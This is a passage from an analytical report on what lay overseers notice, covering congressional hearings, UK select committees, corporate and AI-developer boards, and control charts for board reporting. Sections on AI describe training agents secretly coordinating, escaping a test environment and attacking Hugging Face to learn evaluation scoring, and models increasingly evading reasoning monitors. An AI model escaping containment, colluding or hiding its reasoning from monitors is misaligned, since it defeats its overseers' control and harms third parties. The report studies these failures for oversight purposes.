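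Lupia and McCubbins (1994) think legislators can learn about subjects in which they are not experts, since they have many sources of expert advice and can use that advice to judge what other experts are doing. This is a fair point about pesticides or nuclear power, where independent scientists disagree in public, but it is less reassuring when everyone who knows about the problem has the same employer. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that even after someone raises an alarm, individual legislators still have to decide whether to intervene, and that political scientists know much less about that decision than about the rules that make alarms possible.

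### Who testifies at hearings

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) uses data on 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and their 755,540 witnesses. About 25 percent of the witnesses came from federal agencies, 17 percent from businesses and their trade associations, and 8 percent from universities and think tanks. Fewer than 3 percent were ordinary citizens.

Ban and colleagues measured which witnesses provide analysis by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House testimony from 1997 to 2016. Agency officials and researchers used the most, and citizens and religious groups used the fewest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. This is a crude measure, because an official can say "data" and "estimate" often and still leave out the most important figure. Officials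 also often have a stake in what the committee concludes, since some of the most analytical witnesses at a hearing about an agency are likely to work there.

Committees seek analysis mainly before they have committed themselves. At House hearings on possible legislation, they invited relatively more officials and researchers when no bill was under discussion. When there was a bill, they invited relatively more witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them who will support it. Party conflict also affects whom they invite. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points (about 7.5 percent of their usual share), and researchers' share rose by two points (about a fifth). The fall in officials' share was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. These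 estimates exclude hearings whose main purpose was oversight, where the pattern could be different.

### Speeches in place of questions

Members also use hearings to make speeches. Park, in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), measured this in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. She defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Online workers read pairs of short passages and chose the one that better fit this definition. After 30,000 comparisons of 3,000 passages, Park trained a statistical model to score about a million statements from 0 to 100. On 300 held-out passages, the model's scores correlated at 0.70 with scores based on the workers' choices.

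Park argues that members make speeches when they have little power to make laws. The same member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority party than in the majority when different parties controlled the House and the White House, and 1.3 points higher when one party controlled both. Ordinary members of the four most powerful committees, whose chairs introduce most of the important bills, scored 47.9 on those committees and 45.4 on their others. Members of committees on foreign affairs and security, where the president dominates, scored 46.6 on those committees and 44.6 on their others. These differences are modest. The largest is a little over half the typical variation in one member's score from one two-year Congress to the next.

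A high grandstanding score does not always mean bad oversight. In one of the examples Park used to train her workers, a member praises a programme and asks why an agency proposed to cut it by nearly 40 percent. The workers were supposed to rate this as more grandstanding than a neutral question about military health care, yet an agency should have to explain a cut of that size. The scores are also relative, so they don't show what share of a hearing goes to speeches.

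Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes Park's finding that a member's vote share tends to increase when the member grandstands more than in the previous Congress. A member who instead spends five minutes asking how often a safety valve fails may learn something useful, but few voters will hear about it.

### Fewer hearings on solutions

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones found in *Congressional dysfunction* (2016) that members of Congress were increasingly hearing only one side of an issue and spending less time learning about possible solutions. Their later chapter, *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (2020), breaks down 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 by subject. They used published summaries to classify each hearing as mainly about a problem, an existing policy or a proposed solution. They counted a hearing as exploratory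 if witnesses offered more than one view or gave information without taking sides.

| Subject | Witnesses per hearing | About a proposed solution | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 11 | 44% | 69% |
| Science and technology | 8 | 31% | 71% |
| Environment | 15 | 51% | 75% |
| Energy | 12 | 43% | 75% |
| Health | 10 | 30% | 65% |
| Defence | 9 | 47% | 81% |
| Banking and commerce | 9 | 30% | 55% |

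The share of hearings about solutions fell significantly in 12 of the 19 subjects tracked over time. It fell fastest in science and technology, by about four percentage points per Congress. I would not trust the exact rate, because it rests on only 309 hearings and would add up to a 76-point fall over the whole period.

 The direction of the change is more believable than its speed.

Hearings about solutions can decline without a decline in oversight, because hearings on how an agency is carrying out an existing policy are counted separately and are closer to what most people mean by oversight. But with fewer hearings about solutions, members may vote on bills whose details nobody has examined. In 2015 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on a bill against human trafficking. Four senators and four campaigners spoke, all in favour, and none discussed the text in much detail. The bill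 contained a restriction on abortion funding that was easy to read in the text, but the committee had not drawn attention to it. Democrats noticed it only when the bill was due for debate, two months after its introduction.

*Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) finds more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in those about solutions or existing policies, and suggests that media coverage encourages it. A shift away from solutions could therefore have increased grandstanding, though Park found only a trivial increase between 1997 and 2016.

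### Secret agencies

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, is hard to apply to intelligence agencies because outsiders seldom know what the agencies are doing. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress has left its oversight of these agencies weak, and that the institution is more to blame than either party. The two main weaknesses she identifies are limited expertise and too little control over the agencies' budgets.

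Both weaknesses persist because legislators would have to give something up to fix them. Farmers watch the agriculture committees and reward members who learn the subject, but intelligence has no such constituency. The House limits how long most members can serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did the same until 2004, so members often had to leave once they had learned enough to be useful. Separate committees control most of the money and don't want to give up that power. The National Interest's *The Importance and Limits of Congressional Oversight* supports proposals to consolidate the committees, but predicts that the benefit would mostly be less distraction for the officials who deal with them.

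Secrecy can prevent even a well-informed legislator from explaining a concern to the public. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that people would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying that he meant the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Most legislators began to examine the programme closely only after the leak.

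Closed meetings remove the audience for speeches. The House Intelligence Committee scored low for grandstanding in Park's data, but she could measure only its public hearings, and the committee holds most of its major hearings in private. Members may ask better questions without an audience, but, as Zegart argues, they get no public credit for doing so.

### Select committees in the United Kingdom

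The House of Commons select committees that follow government departments have less party conflict than American committees, so they should do much better if American party politics were the main problem. Each usually has about 11 members from several parties. They don't amend bills, the whole House has elected most of their chairs since 2010, and members normally try to agree on a single report. But most members are still lay people on most of the subjects they examine.

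The committees have some influence. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven of them between 1997 and 2010 and found that the government accepted about 40 percent of the committees' recommendations, though it accepted small changes more readily than large ones. Officials also took care over some decisions because they feared having to defend them before a committee. Marc Geddes, who worked for a select committee as part of his research, describes in *Dramas at Westminster* (2020) how members with little time rely on briefings and suggested questions from staff. Some members become specialists, while others mainly pursue their constituents' concerns or hardly attend.

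Bevan, Jennings and Pickup compared the subjects of 8,381 select committee reports from 1997 to 2014 with those of American hearings. They wanted to know whether committees react to signs of trouble, such as crime or economic figures, or to what the public considers a problem. Committees can easily miss a structural risk in either case, because there may be no official statistic for it and the public may not be worried about it.

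The Post Office's Horizon accounting system was such a risk. Its errors made money appear to be missing from local branches. Courts relied on Horizon's data to convict more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

 Sub-postmasters could see the harm but could not prove its cause, since only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could inspect the software.

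The Commons business committee held a hearing on Horizon in February 2015. An investigator told members that the Post Office was withholding files he needed. The Post Office's chief executive defended the system, and so did the head of the sub-postmasters' federation. One would most expect the federation to raise the alarm, but a High Court judge later found that it was not independent of the Post Office. The committee had heard the essential complaint, but its members could not test the software, and a general election soon ended the inquiry. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament did not quash the sub-postmasters' convictions as a group until May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

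One case is not enough to separate the effects of lay membership from those of a short inquiry or limited powers. But members at that hearing lacked a way to check the Post Office's claims, and committees in any country could have that problem. Grandstanding and party conflict explain little of what went wrong there.

### Work outside the hearing room

Committees usually gather information before a hearing and use the hearing to present it, so critics may be judging hearings by a purpose they don't have. In *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023), a former staff member says that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." Hearings can also influence an agency because they take effort to hold. In the model in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a committee holds hearings to show how willing it is to pass a bill overruling the agency. The agency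 can then offer a compromise, even if no member learned anything from the hearing.

There is some evidence that hearings change behaviour. Feinstein examined more than 14,000 agency infractions and found that those that received a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. Committees may choose problems that agencies can fix easily, which would exaggerate the effect. The data also include only problems that somebody had already identified, so they reveal little about unnoticed risks.

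Hearings can also build a useful record. House investigators examining the 737 MAX obtained many internal Boeing documents, including the 2015 email about the sensor, and Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020. This was good technical scrutiny by a lay body, but it came after the plane had crashed twice.

Much routine oversight never reaches a hearing. Selin and Moore found that between 1999 and 2021, the two congressional committees with the broadest oversight duties held 3,061 hearings, issued 744 investigative reports and received 6,248 documents from GAO auditors. Only 42 percent of the reports were connected to a hearing, and 39 percent were bipartisan. Researchers who study only hearings will therefore miss a lot of scrutiny and will probably overestimate how partisan it is. These findings may not apply to other committees, and the count leaves out letters and phone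 calls to agencies, which could be even more common.

Some of this work, especially GAO's audits, resembles a police patrol, but this kind of oversight has declined. The House committee's chair received an average of 271 GAO documents a year under Dan Burton, who led it until 2003, and 87 a year in the Congress that began in 2019. Selin and Moore suggest that members may now have other sources of information. Their figures also don't show whether anyone read the documents.

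Committee staff also do not always focus on the larger risks. One Senate subcommittee examining the Department of Energy's contracts issued a one-page report on the department's plan to buy $13,000 treadmills for the couriers who transport nuclear materials. The longest report in the collection, at 3,592 pages, was about President Clinton's clemency decisions. Oversight of less conspicuous subjects can still get results. Senator Claire McCaskill opened a 2011 hearing on food service contracts by remarking on the empty seats and admitting that the subject was "not the sexiest in Washington." Soon afterwards, Congress passed a spending law that changed the Department of Agriculture's powers over such contracts.

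## Which AI risks do boards and legislatures see, and which do they miss?

Most companies buy AI from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and use it for programming, customer service or office work. Their boards mainly need to consider the risks to the company, while legislators and the developers' boards also have to consider the risks to everyone else. A supermarket's directors are probably not neglecting anything if they never discuss whether frontier models might escape human control, because they could do little about it.

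### What companies tell investors

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). These disclosures appear in annual filings that lawyers help write, and companies make them partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The increase suggests that companies now expect blame if AI goes wrong, but it is weak evidence of what directors discuss.

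The Conference Board had published a breakdown in October 2025, when the share was 72 percent. Reputational damage was the most common risk, cited by 38 percent of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent. Under reputation, 45 companies mentioned AI projects that disappoint and 42 mentioned mistakes in front of customers. Changing regulation was mentioned by 41 companies, and intellectual property disputes by 24.

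A single event, such as an offensive reply from a chatbot or a lawsuit over copyright, is enough to reveal most of these risks. The closest thing to a structural risk in the breakdown is reliance on outside suppliers, which 18 companies mentioned as a security weakness. The breakdown has no category for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting outside their instructions, or for employees gradually losing the ability to check the AI's work.

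The Conference Board also asked 130 executives which AI risks mattered most to their companies. Cybersecurity and data breaches led with 58 percent, ahead of privacy (33 percent), problems with operations and implementation (28 percent) and legal liability (27 percent). Workforce and environmental risks ranked much lower (Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*). Yet 75 percent of the executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years.

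These answers are consistent because the executives ranked risks to their own companies, and layoffs can hurt workers while raising profits. A board that works for shareholders may be right to spend little time on layoffs, but a legislature that did the same would ignore much of the harm. The survey covered executives rather than directors, but it still matters for boards because executives decide what goes into the board pack.

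### How many directors understand AI?

Estimates of AI expertise on boards differ by a factor of about seven. The Conference Board reports that disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025, though its announcement does not make clear whether these are shares of directors or of companies. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) counts almost 700 outside directors with AI skills, around one-fifth of the total.

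Morgan Stanley's figure relies on a classification by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote. Of the directors whom ISS credits with AI skills, 62 percent joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so most were probably not running a company when it adopted tools like ChatGPT. The ISS label therefore seems generous. Only 8 percent of the more than 200 directors surveyed in late 2025 for Diligent's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) reported strong AI expertise on their boards, the lowest figure for any subject. By any of these measures, most directors are lay people on AI.

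### Agenda time without figures

Some boards do discuss AI. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), NACD, an association of American directors, asked 146 respondents what their boards had done about AI.

| Activity | Share of boards |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% |
| Asked how AI could affect workforce needs | 53% |
| Assessed the risks of AI | 49% |
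| Adopted a framework for governing AI | 36% |
| Checked where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set up an education plan for directors | 18% |
| Established metrics for management's reports | 6% |

Ten times as many boards had set aside time for AI as had decided what figures management should report. Without such figures, directors are much like the chairman at Pike River, who asked about gas but had nothing to compare with the manager's answer. A director might ask whether the company's AI agents are under control, and a manager might honestly reply that there have been no serious problems. That answer means little if nobody has counted the agents or checked what they can access.

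Surveys of boards' AI policies are less informative. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8 percent, disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Among the hundred largest, *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half did. Many boards probably discuss AI without disclosing it. Sources also disagree about what a widely repeated figure of 22 percent measures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) says it is the share of directors whose boards have formal policies on AI governance or oversight, while Diligent, whose survey produced the figure, says it refers to rules for directors' own use of AI.

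### Mythos and the rise of cybersecurity

NACD's quarterly survey asks directors for the top issues on their boards' next agendas. In the survey that closed on 1 April 2026, 54 percent chose AI and 38 percent chose cybersecurity (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). Later that month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In Sikora's next survey, in June, the shares were 65 and 43 percent. He attributes the rise partly to Mythos, which some directors mentioned by name.

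This is what we would expect from availability, but the surveys had only 108 and 132 respondents, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If we treat them as random samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in AI's share runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24, and the interval for cybersecurity runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 18. The longer trend for AI is much clearer, since only 27 percent of directors chose it in early 2025.

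It was also reasonable for directors to pay more attention to cybersecurity. The news about Mythos was evidence of a real increase in risk, because companies are more exposed if attackers can find flaws more cheaply. It is harder to know whether directors then asked useful questions. In *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* (Pellet, 2026), the security consultant Greg Sullivan says that attackers with AI can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Companies often repair flaws in order of severity, so a board could see the number of severe flaws fall while attackers have as many ways in as before. The count would then mislead directors much as BP's injury rate did. Sullivan has a commercial interest because he sells advice on cyber risk, but his argument can be judged separately from that interest.

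Directors seem to think about AI risk mainly as a data problem. In Diligent's survey, 63 percent of boards had included cyber events in their crisis planning, but only 27 percent had included AI-related risks. When choosing topics for the next agenda, 44 percent of directors picked AI and other technology, and 1 percent picked risks from suppliers and other third parties. A company that relies on one developer's model for customer service, programming and fraud checks may have a large third-party risk, since a single fault could stop all three. Directors may well have counted this risk under AI, so the 1 percent figure does not prove that they ignore it.

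Some directors also use AI to oversee the company. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors, of whom 82 percent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months and about 30 percent had used it to summarise board papers. Only 6 percent had a formal policy written for the board. A summary may well help a director who has a few hours to read 600 pages, but if it omits a paragraph about overdue inspections, the director will not know to ask about them. It is unclear how often this happens.

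### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The boards of AI developers have more direct power over frontier AI. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation oversees the company, and the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 on the condition that directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

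In 2024, OpenAI listed four members of its Safety and Security Committee: the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter was the only AI researcher, so the committee was roughly a lay body. The OpenAI Foundation added a second AI researcher in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined from the US government's centre for AI standards.

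According to Fortune (2025), the committee's work could cover both a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot that damages people's mental health. Kolter said the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues," but this does not show how it divides its time among them.

The best public evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others many more times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. A committee that delays releases does more than approve whatever management proposes, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

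Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, doubts that the committee has enough support. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a safety or security decision. The committee may still have staff and a clear definition that outsiders don't know about.

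The way information reaches the committee may matter more. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore depends on the people it oversees for information, as in the model of friendly boards. The briefings also tie scrutiny to releases, which come with a date, a document and a decision to make. A danger that develops during training or testing has none of these, though the committee's formal powers cover it.

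### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the company's board and advises the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. When Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, best known for running the drug company Novartis, would join the board, it said that directors appointed by the trust now form a majority.

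The trust's main power is therefore over who oversees the company. This could affect every board decision, including those about dangers nobody has thought of yet. But trustees who oppose a model's release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slower than having a committee order a delay. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy did require management to share its reasoning with the board and the trust before releasing a model that might need stronger safeguards.

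Very little is public about what the trustees discuss. Researchers studied Israeli boards and American IRBs from minutes or recordings, but neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust publishes minutes. Outsiders can compare the two bodies' powers and membership, but not how they spend their time.

### What members of Congress ask about

The subjects of congressional hearings, which are mostly public, give a rough idea of what legislators notice. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings in 2023 and 2024 under the heading "Oversight of A.I." Three dealt with regulation in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. In September 2025, another Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

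Lay legislators sometimes hear about structural risks, as they did at the hearing with insiders. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models. No theft had taken place, and the senators heard about the problem because they had invited someone who had worked there.

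A House roundtable in April 2026 offers a small sample of what individual members worry about. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) names eight members, of whom seven raised a concern:

| Concern | Members |
|---|---|
| Federal employees putting sensitive data into chatbots | 1 |
| Pornographic images that use a real person's likeness | 1 |
| AI that refuses to let the military take lethal action | 1 |
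| AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effect on the climate | 1 |
| Social upheaval, or Congress acting too late | 2 |
| Humans "engineering our own destruction" | 1 |

The eighth member praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Many members also worried about Mythos.

One of these members asked directly about the largest possible harm, whether AI might destroy humanity, but that worry was hard to turn into a question that someone could check. Robert Atkinson, a panellist from a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, and a lay legislator had no obvious way to test that answer. It would have been easier to ask how often a developer's safety monitors miss an agent that breaks its rules, and whether that rate is rising. None of the members' reported remarks concerned monitoring. The closest remark came from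 Atkinson, who called for government funding of AI safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work."

One roundtable cannot represent Congress, and a reporter will tend to choose the most quotable remarks. Members may also have asked better questions in letters or through their staff. To find out how Congress divides its attention, someone would have to sort every AI hearing since 2023 by the kind of risk discussed and count the follow-up.

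### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months after the roundtable, agents from OpenAI broke into another company. Not For Private Gain's account relies mainly on what OpenAI and its researchers have disclosed. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing began to communicate on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand the significance of this. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

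The agents then regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to the police. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

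METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's investigation. As of September, the public did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company's disclosure. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's claim that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026).

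This incident is fairly easy for a lay board or legislature to understand because it has a date, a victim and a company to hold responsible. Hundreds of agents secretly coordinating an attack is also unusually vivid for a technical failure.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can have a second model read this text and flag signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around a restriction. This monitoring works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is going to do.

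Monitoring AI models by reading their reasoning is becoming less reliable. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

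It would be unfair to compare the official response to this report with the response to the break-in, because the report appeared only in early December. But in July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from the institute and several leading developers, had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that new training methods could make visible reasoning less informative. That warning gave officials a year's more notice of the monitoring problem than they had of the break-in.

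The gradual decline in how much a model's reasoning reveals did receive official scrutiny, since the institute that measured it is part of the British government. But that scrutiny came from specialists, whereas the break-in also drew in the police and a state government. The law explains part of the difference. California could sue over an attack on a particular company, but nobody can easily sue over a decline that has no victim yet and results from many developers' choices over several generations of models.

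It is hard to say whether this division of attention was a mistake. Legislators might achieve little by spending time on monitoring if nobody has worked out what the law should require. The lawsuit could also make every developer more careful. The strongest reason to suspect a misallocation is that monitoring could help catch many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds that have not yet caused an incident.

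### Can a vivid incident expose a structural fault?

The break-in itself revealed structural faults, which makes the contrast between the two cases less sharp. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved. Staff had seen several warning signs, and no rule had made them stop. Few people outside the company would have learned any of this without the attack. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it would update its safety framework and slow model training in the meantime.

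Overseers who spend time on a vivid incident may be using it to learn about the system that produced it. The Baker Panel did this when it examined four refineries besides the one that had exploded. A board will learn much more by asking which other evaluations run without monitors than by asking only whether OpenAI has fixed the vulnerability the agents used.

However, an incident mostly reveals the faults that contributed to it. After the break-in, the obvious remedy is to run monitors on everything. Suppose a company does so (the numbers are invented, and misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work):

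| | Work that monitors cover | Misbehaviour they recognise when they see it | Misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| After the remedy | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Two generations of models later | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The remedy helps a great deal at first, but as the models' reasoning becomes less informative, the company catches slightly less misbehaviour than it did before the incident. Coverage, shown in the first column, is easy to report and stays at 100 percent, so a director who sees only that column will believe the problem is solved. To report the second column, the company would have to plant misbehaviour and count how much the monitors find.

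After the Texas City refinery explosion, BP's directors were better informed about refineries but still lacked useful figures about wells. Overseers of AI could make a similar mistake if they judge developers mainly by whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face happens again.

### Nine AI risks compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, of how the risks probably look to a lay overseer in December 2026. They don't rank the risks by size.

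| Risk | Salience | Legibility | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into a company's systems | High | Medium: a breach is clear, but exposure to one is not | The company's security staff |
| Employees put confidential data into outside chatbots | Medium | High | IT staff |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people | High | High | The victims |
| Chatbots harm vulnerable users | High | Medium: the harm is clear, but its cause often is not | Families |
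| AI agents break out of a test and attack others | High since July 2026 | Medium | The developer's engineers or the company under attack |
| AI displaces many workers | Medium | Medium: statistics exist, but the cause is disputed | The workers |
| A company depends on one AI supplier for many tasks | Low until an outage | Medium: a list of contracts would reveal much of it | IT and purchasing staff |
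| Employees lose the ability to check AI's work | Low | Low | Experienced colleagues |
| Frontier models become harder to monitor | Low | Low | Safety researchers at developers and government institutes |

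## Which ways of presenting risk direct attention better?

Some risks, such as the methane at Pike River, are hard for lay overseers to judge only because nobody has shown them the figures clearly. Redesigning a page costs much less than recruiting a new board, so it makes sense to try better formats first. Much of the evidence on whether better formats work comes from hospital boards in England, which publish their board papers, so researchers can count the charts.

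### How English hospital boards see their figures

These boards most often use RAG reports, which colour each measure red, amber or green against a target. Directors can read them at a glance, but the colour reflects only the latest figure. *National Health Service (NHS) trust boards adopt statistical process control reporting* (Riley, Burhouse and Nicholas, 2021) describes a hospital where general surgery and rheumatology were both missing their waiting-time targets, and both were marked red with a downward arrow. The same data plotted over time showed that general surgery was improving and rheumatology was getting worse. A board with time to examine only one should probably have chosen rheumatology, but the two looked the same in the RAG report.

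A control chart, also called a statistical process control (SPC) chart, plots a figure over time, with a line at the average and a calculated limit on either side. The limits typically lie three standard deviations from the average (Mohammed, 2008, *Plotting basic control charts*); the standard deviation measures how widely the figures usually spread. A point outside the limits suggests that something unusual happened and is worth asking about, while a point between them is probably ordinary variation.

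These charts used to be rare in board papers. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined one board paper from each of 30 randomly chosen hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Of the 589 charts about quality and safety in those papers, 88 (15 percent) showed the role of chance. Thirteen of the 30 papers had no such chart.

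In one of these papers, a line chart of patients readmitted to hospital had a conspicuous peak in December. Adding control limits showed that the peak was within ordinary variation. Without the limits, a board could easily have spent part of its meeting looking for the cause of a chance result.

### Fourteen incidents a month

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a company counts how often its AI agents break a rule each month and gets these figures from January to December (the numbers are invented): 14, 11, 16, 12, 15, 13, 17, 12, 14, 16, 13, 15.

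A RAG report that turns red above 15 raises alarms in March, July and October. Each time, the directors ask what went wrong, managers promise to deal with it, and the count falls the following month. A month that is unusually high by chance will normally be followed by a lower one even if nobody does anything, so the fall alone doesn't show that the managers' response worked.

To draw a control chart, an analyst first calculates the monthly average, which is 14. The changes from one month to the next, ignoring their direction, are 3, 5, 4, 3, 2, 4, 5, 2, 2, 3 and 2, and their average is 3.18. Multiplying this by 2.66, a standard factor that converts the average change into three standard deviations, gives about 8.5. The limits are 14 ± 8.5, or about 5.5 and 22.5. All twelve months fall between them, so none counts as a signal, but a later month with 24 incidents would.

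Whether a month counts as a signal can depend on how the analyst sets the limits. Another common method for counts assumes that incidents occur independently and at random, and uses the square root of the average as the standard deviation. Its upper limit here is 14 + 3 × √14, or about 25.2, so a month with 24 incidents would not count as a signal. Directors need to know which method the analyst used, but only six of the 72 control charts that Schmidtke and colleagues found in the hospital papers stated where the limits were.

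Control charts can also be slow to reveal gradual deterioration. If the average rises from 14 to 18 and the monthly variation stays the same, each month has only about a 6 percent chance of exceeding the upper limit, so the first signal would take about a year and a half on average.

| What happens | RAG report | Control chart |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve months above | Three red months | No signal |
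| A later month has 24 incidents | Red | Signal |
| The average rises to 18 | Red in about 80% of months | Signal in about 6% of months |
| Incidents double, but monitors catch half as large a share | No change | No change |

A board that remembered the colours from earlier months would notice the rise to 18 sooner with the RAG report. Analysts can make a control chart more sensitive with extra rules, such as treating eight months in a row above the old average as a signal. This rule has about an even chance of detecting the rise within the first eight months. Mohammed also describes charts that add up small deviations over time, which detect small shifts better. Structural risks often grow slowly, so boards that watch for them probably need one of these additions.

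A risk can be unacceptable even when its control chart shows no signals. Fourteen incidents a month may be far too many, however steady the number is. *Statistical process control* (2024) explains that reducing ordinary variation requires changing the process itself, and the same is true of lowering a steady average. For instance, the company might have to give its agents less access to its systems, because investigating one bad month would achieve little. A target is still useful for judging whether the average is too high, and an analyst can draw one on the control chart.

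No format can show a risk that nobody counts. In the last row of the table, agents might break rules 20 times a month while monitors catch 70 percent of the violations, giving 14 recorded incidents. If violations rise to 40 and the monitors catch 35 percent, the board still sees 14. Some of the most serious AI risks, such as employees losing the ability to check an AI's work, may produce no incidents until it is too late. A clear chart of the wrong measure could make directors more confident without making anyone safer, like the injury rate at BP.

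### Spotting a signal and knowing what to do

Format influences what people want to investigate. In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues had health care decision-makers compare hospitals on four measures of cancer care. Some saw league tables, which rank hospitals from best to worst. Others saw funnel plots, which are control charts with wider limits for smaller hospitals, whose figures vary more by chance. For each hospital, participants could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. Those who saw league tables tended to suggest more action.

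This result is expected, because some hospital always comes last in a league table, even if all of them are equally good. According to the surgeons Godavitarne and Robertson, Marshall and colleagues found something similar in 2004, when people who saw death rates in a league table chose more units for investigation than necessary. But fewer investigations are an improvement only if people still investigate the hospitals with real problems, since a chart that discouraged all action would also prevent false alarms.

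In *The use of control charts by laypeople and hospital decision-makers*, Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017) found in two experiments that lay people and hospital staff identified unusual figures more accurately with control charts than with other charts. Participants were less able to apply what they saw to harder questions, such as where to go for treatment or whether to investigate. This is a serious limitation for a board, whose main task is to decide what to investigate.

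The most encouraging evidence comes from two trials that randomly assigned hospitals or departments and found that control charts reduced hospital-acquired infections and harm from surgery. The staff in these trials treated patients and could change their own practice, whereas a board director who sees the same chart once a quarter has far less opportunity to act on it. Staff in the French surgical trial also had three days of training, structured meetings and logbooks.

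### Two studies of the same training

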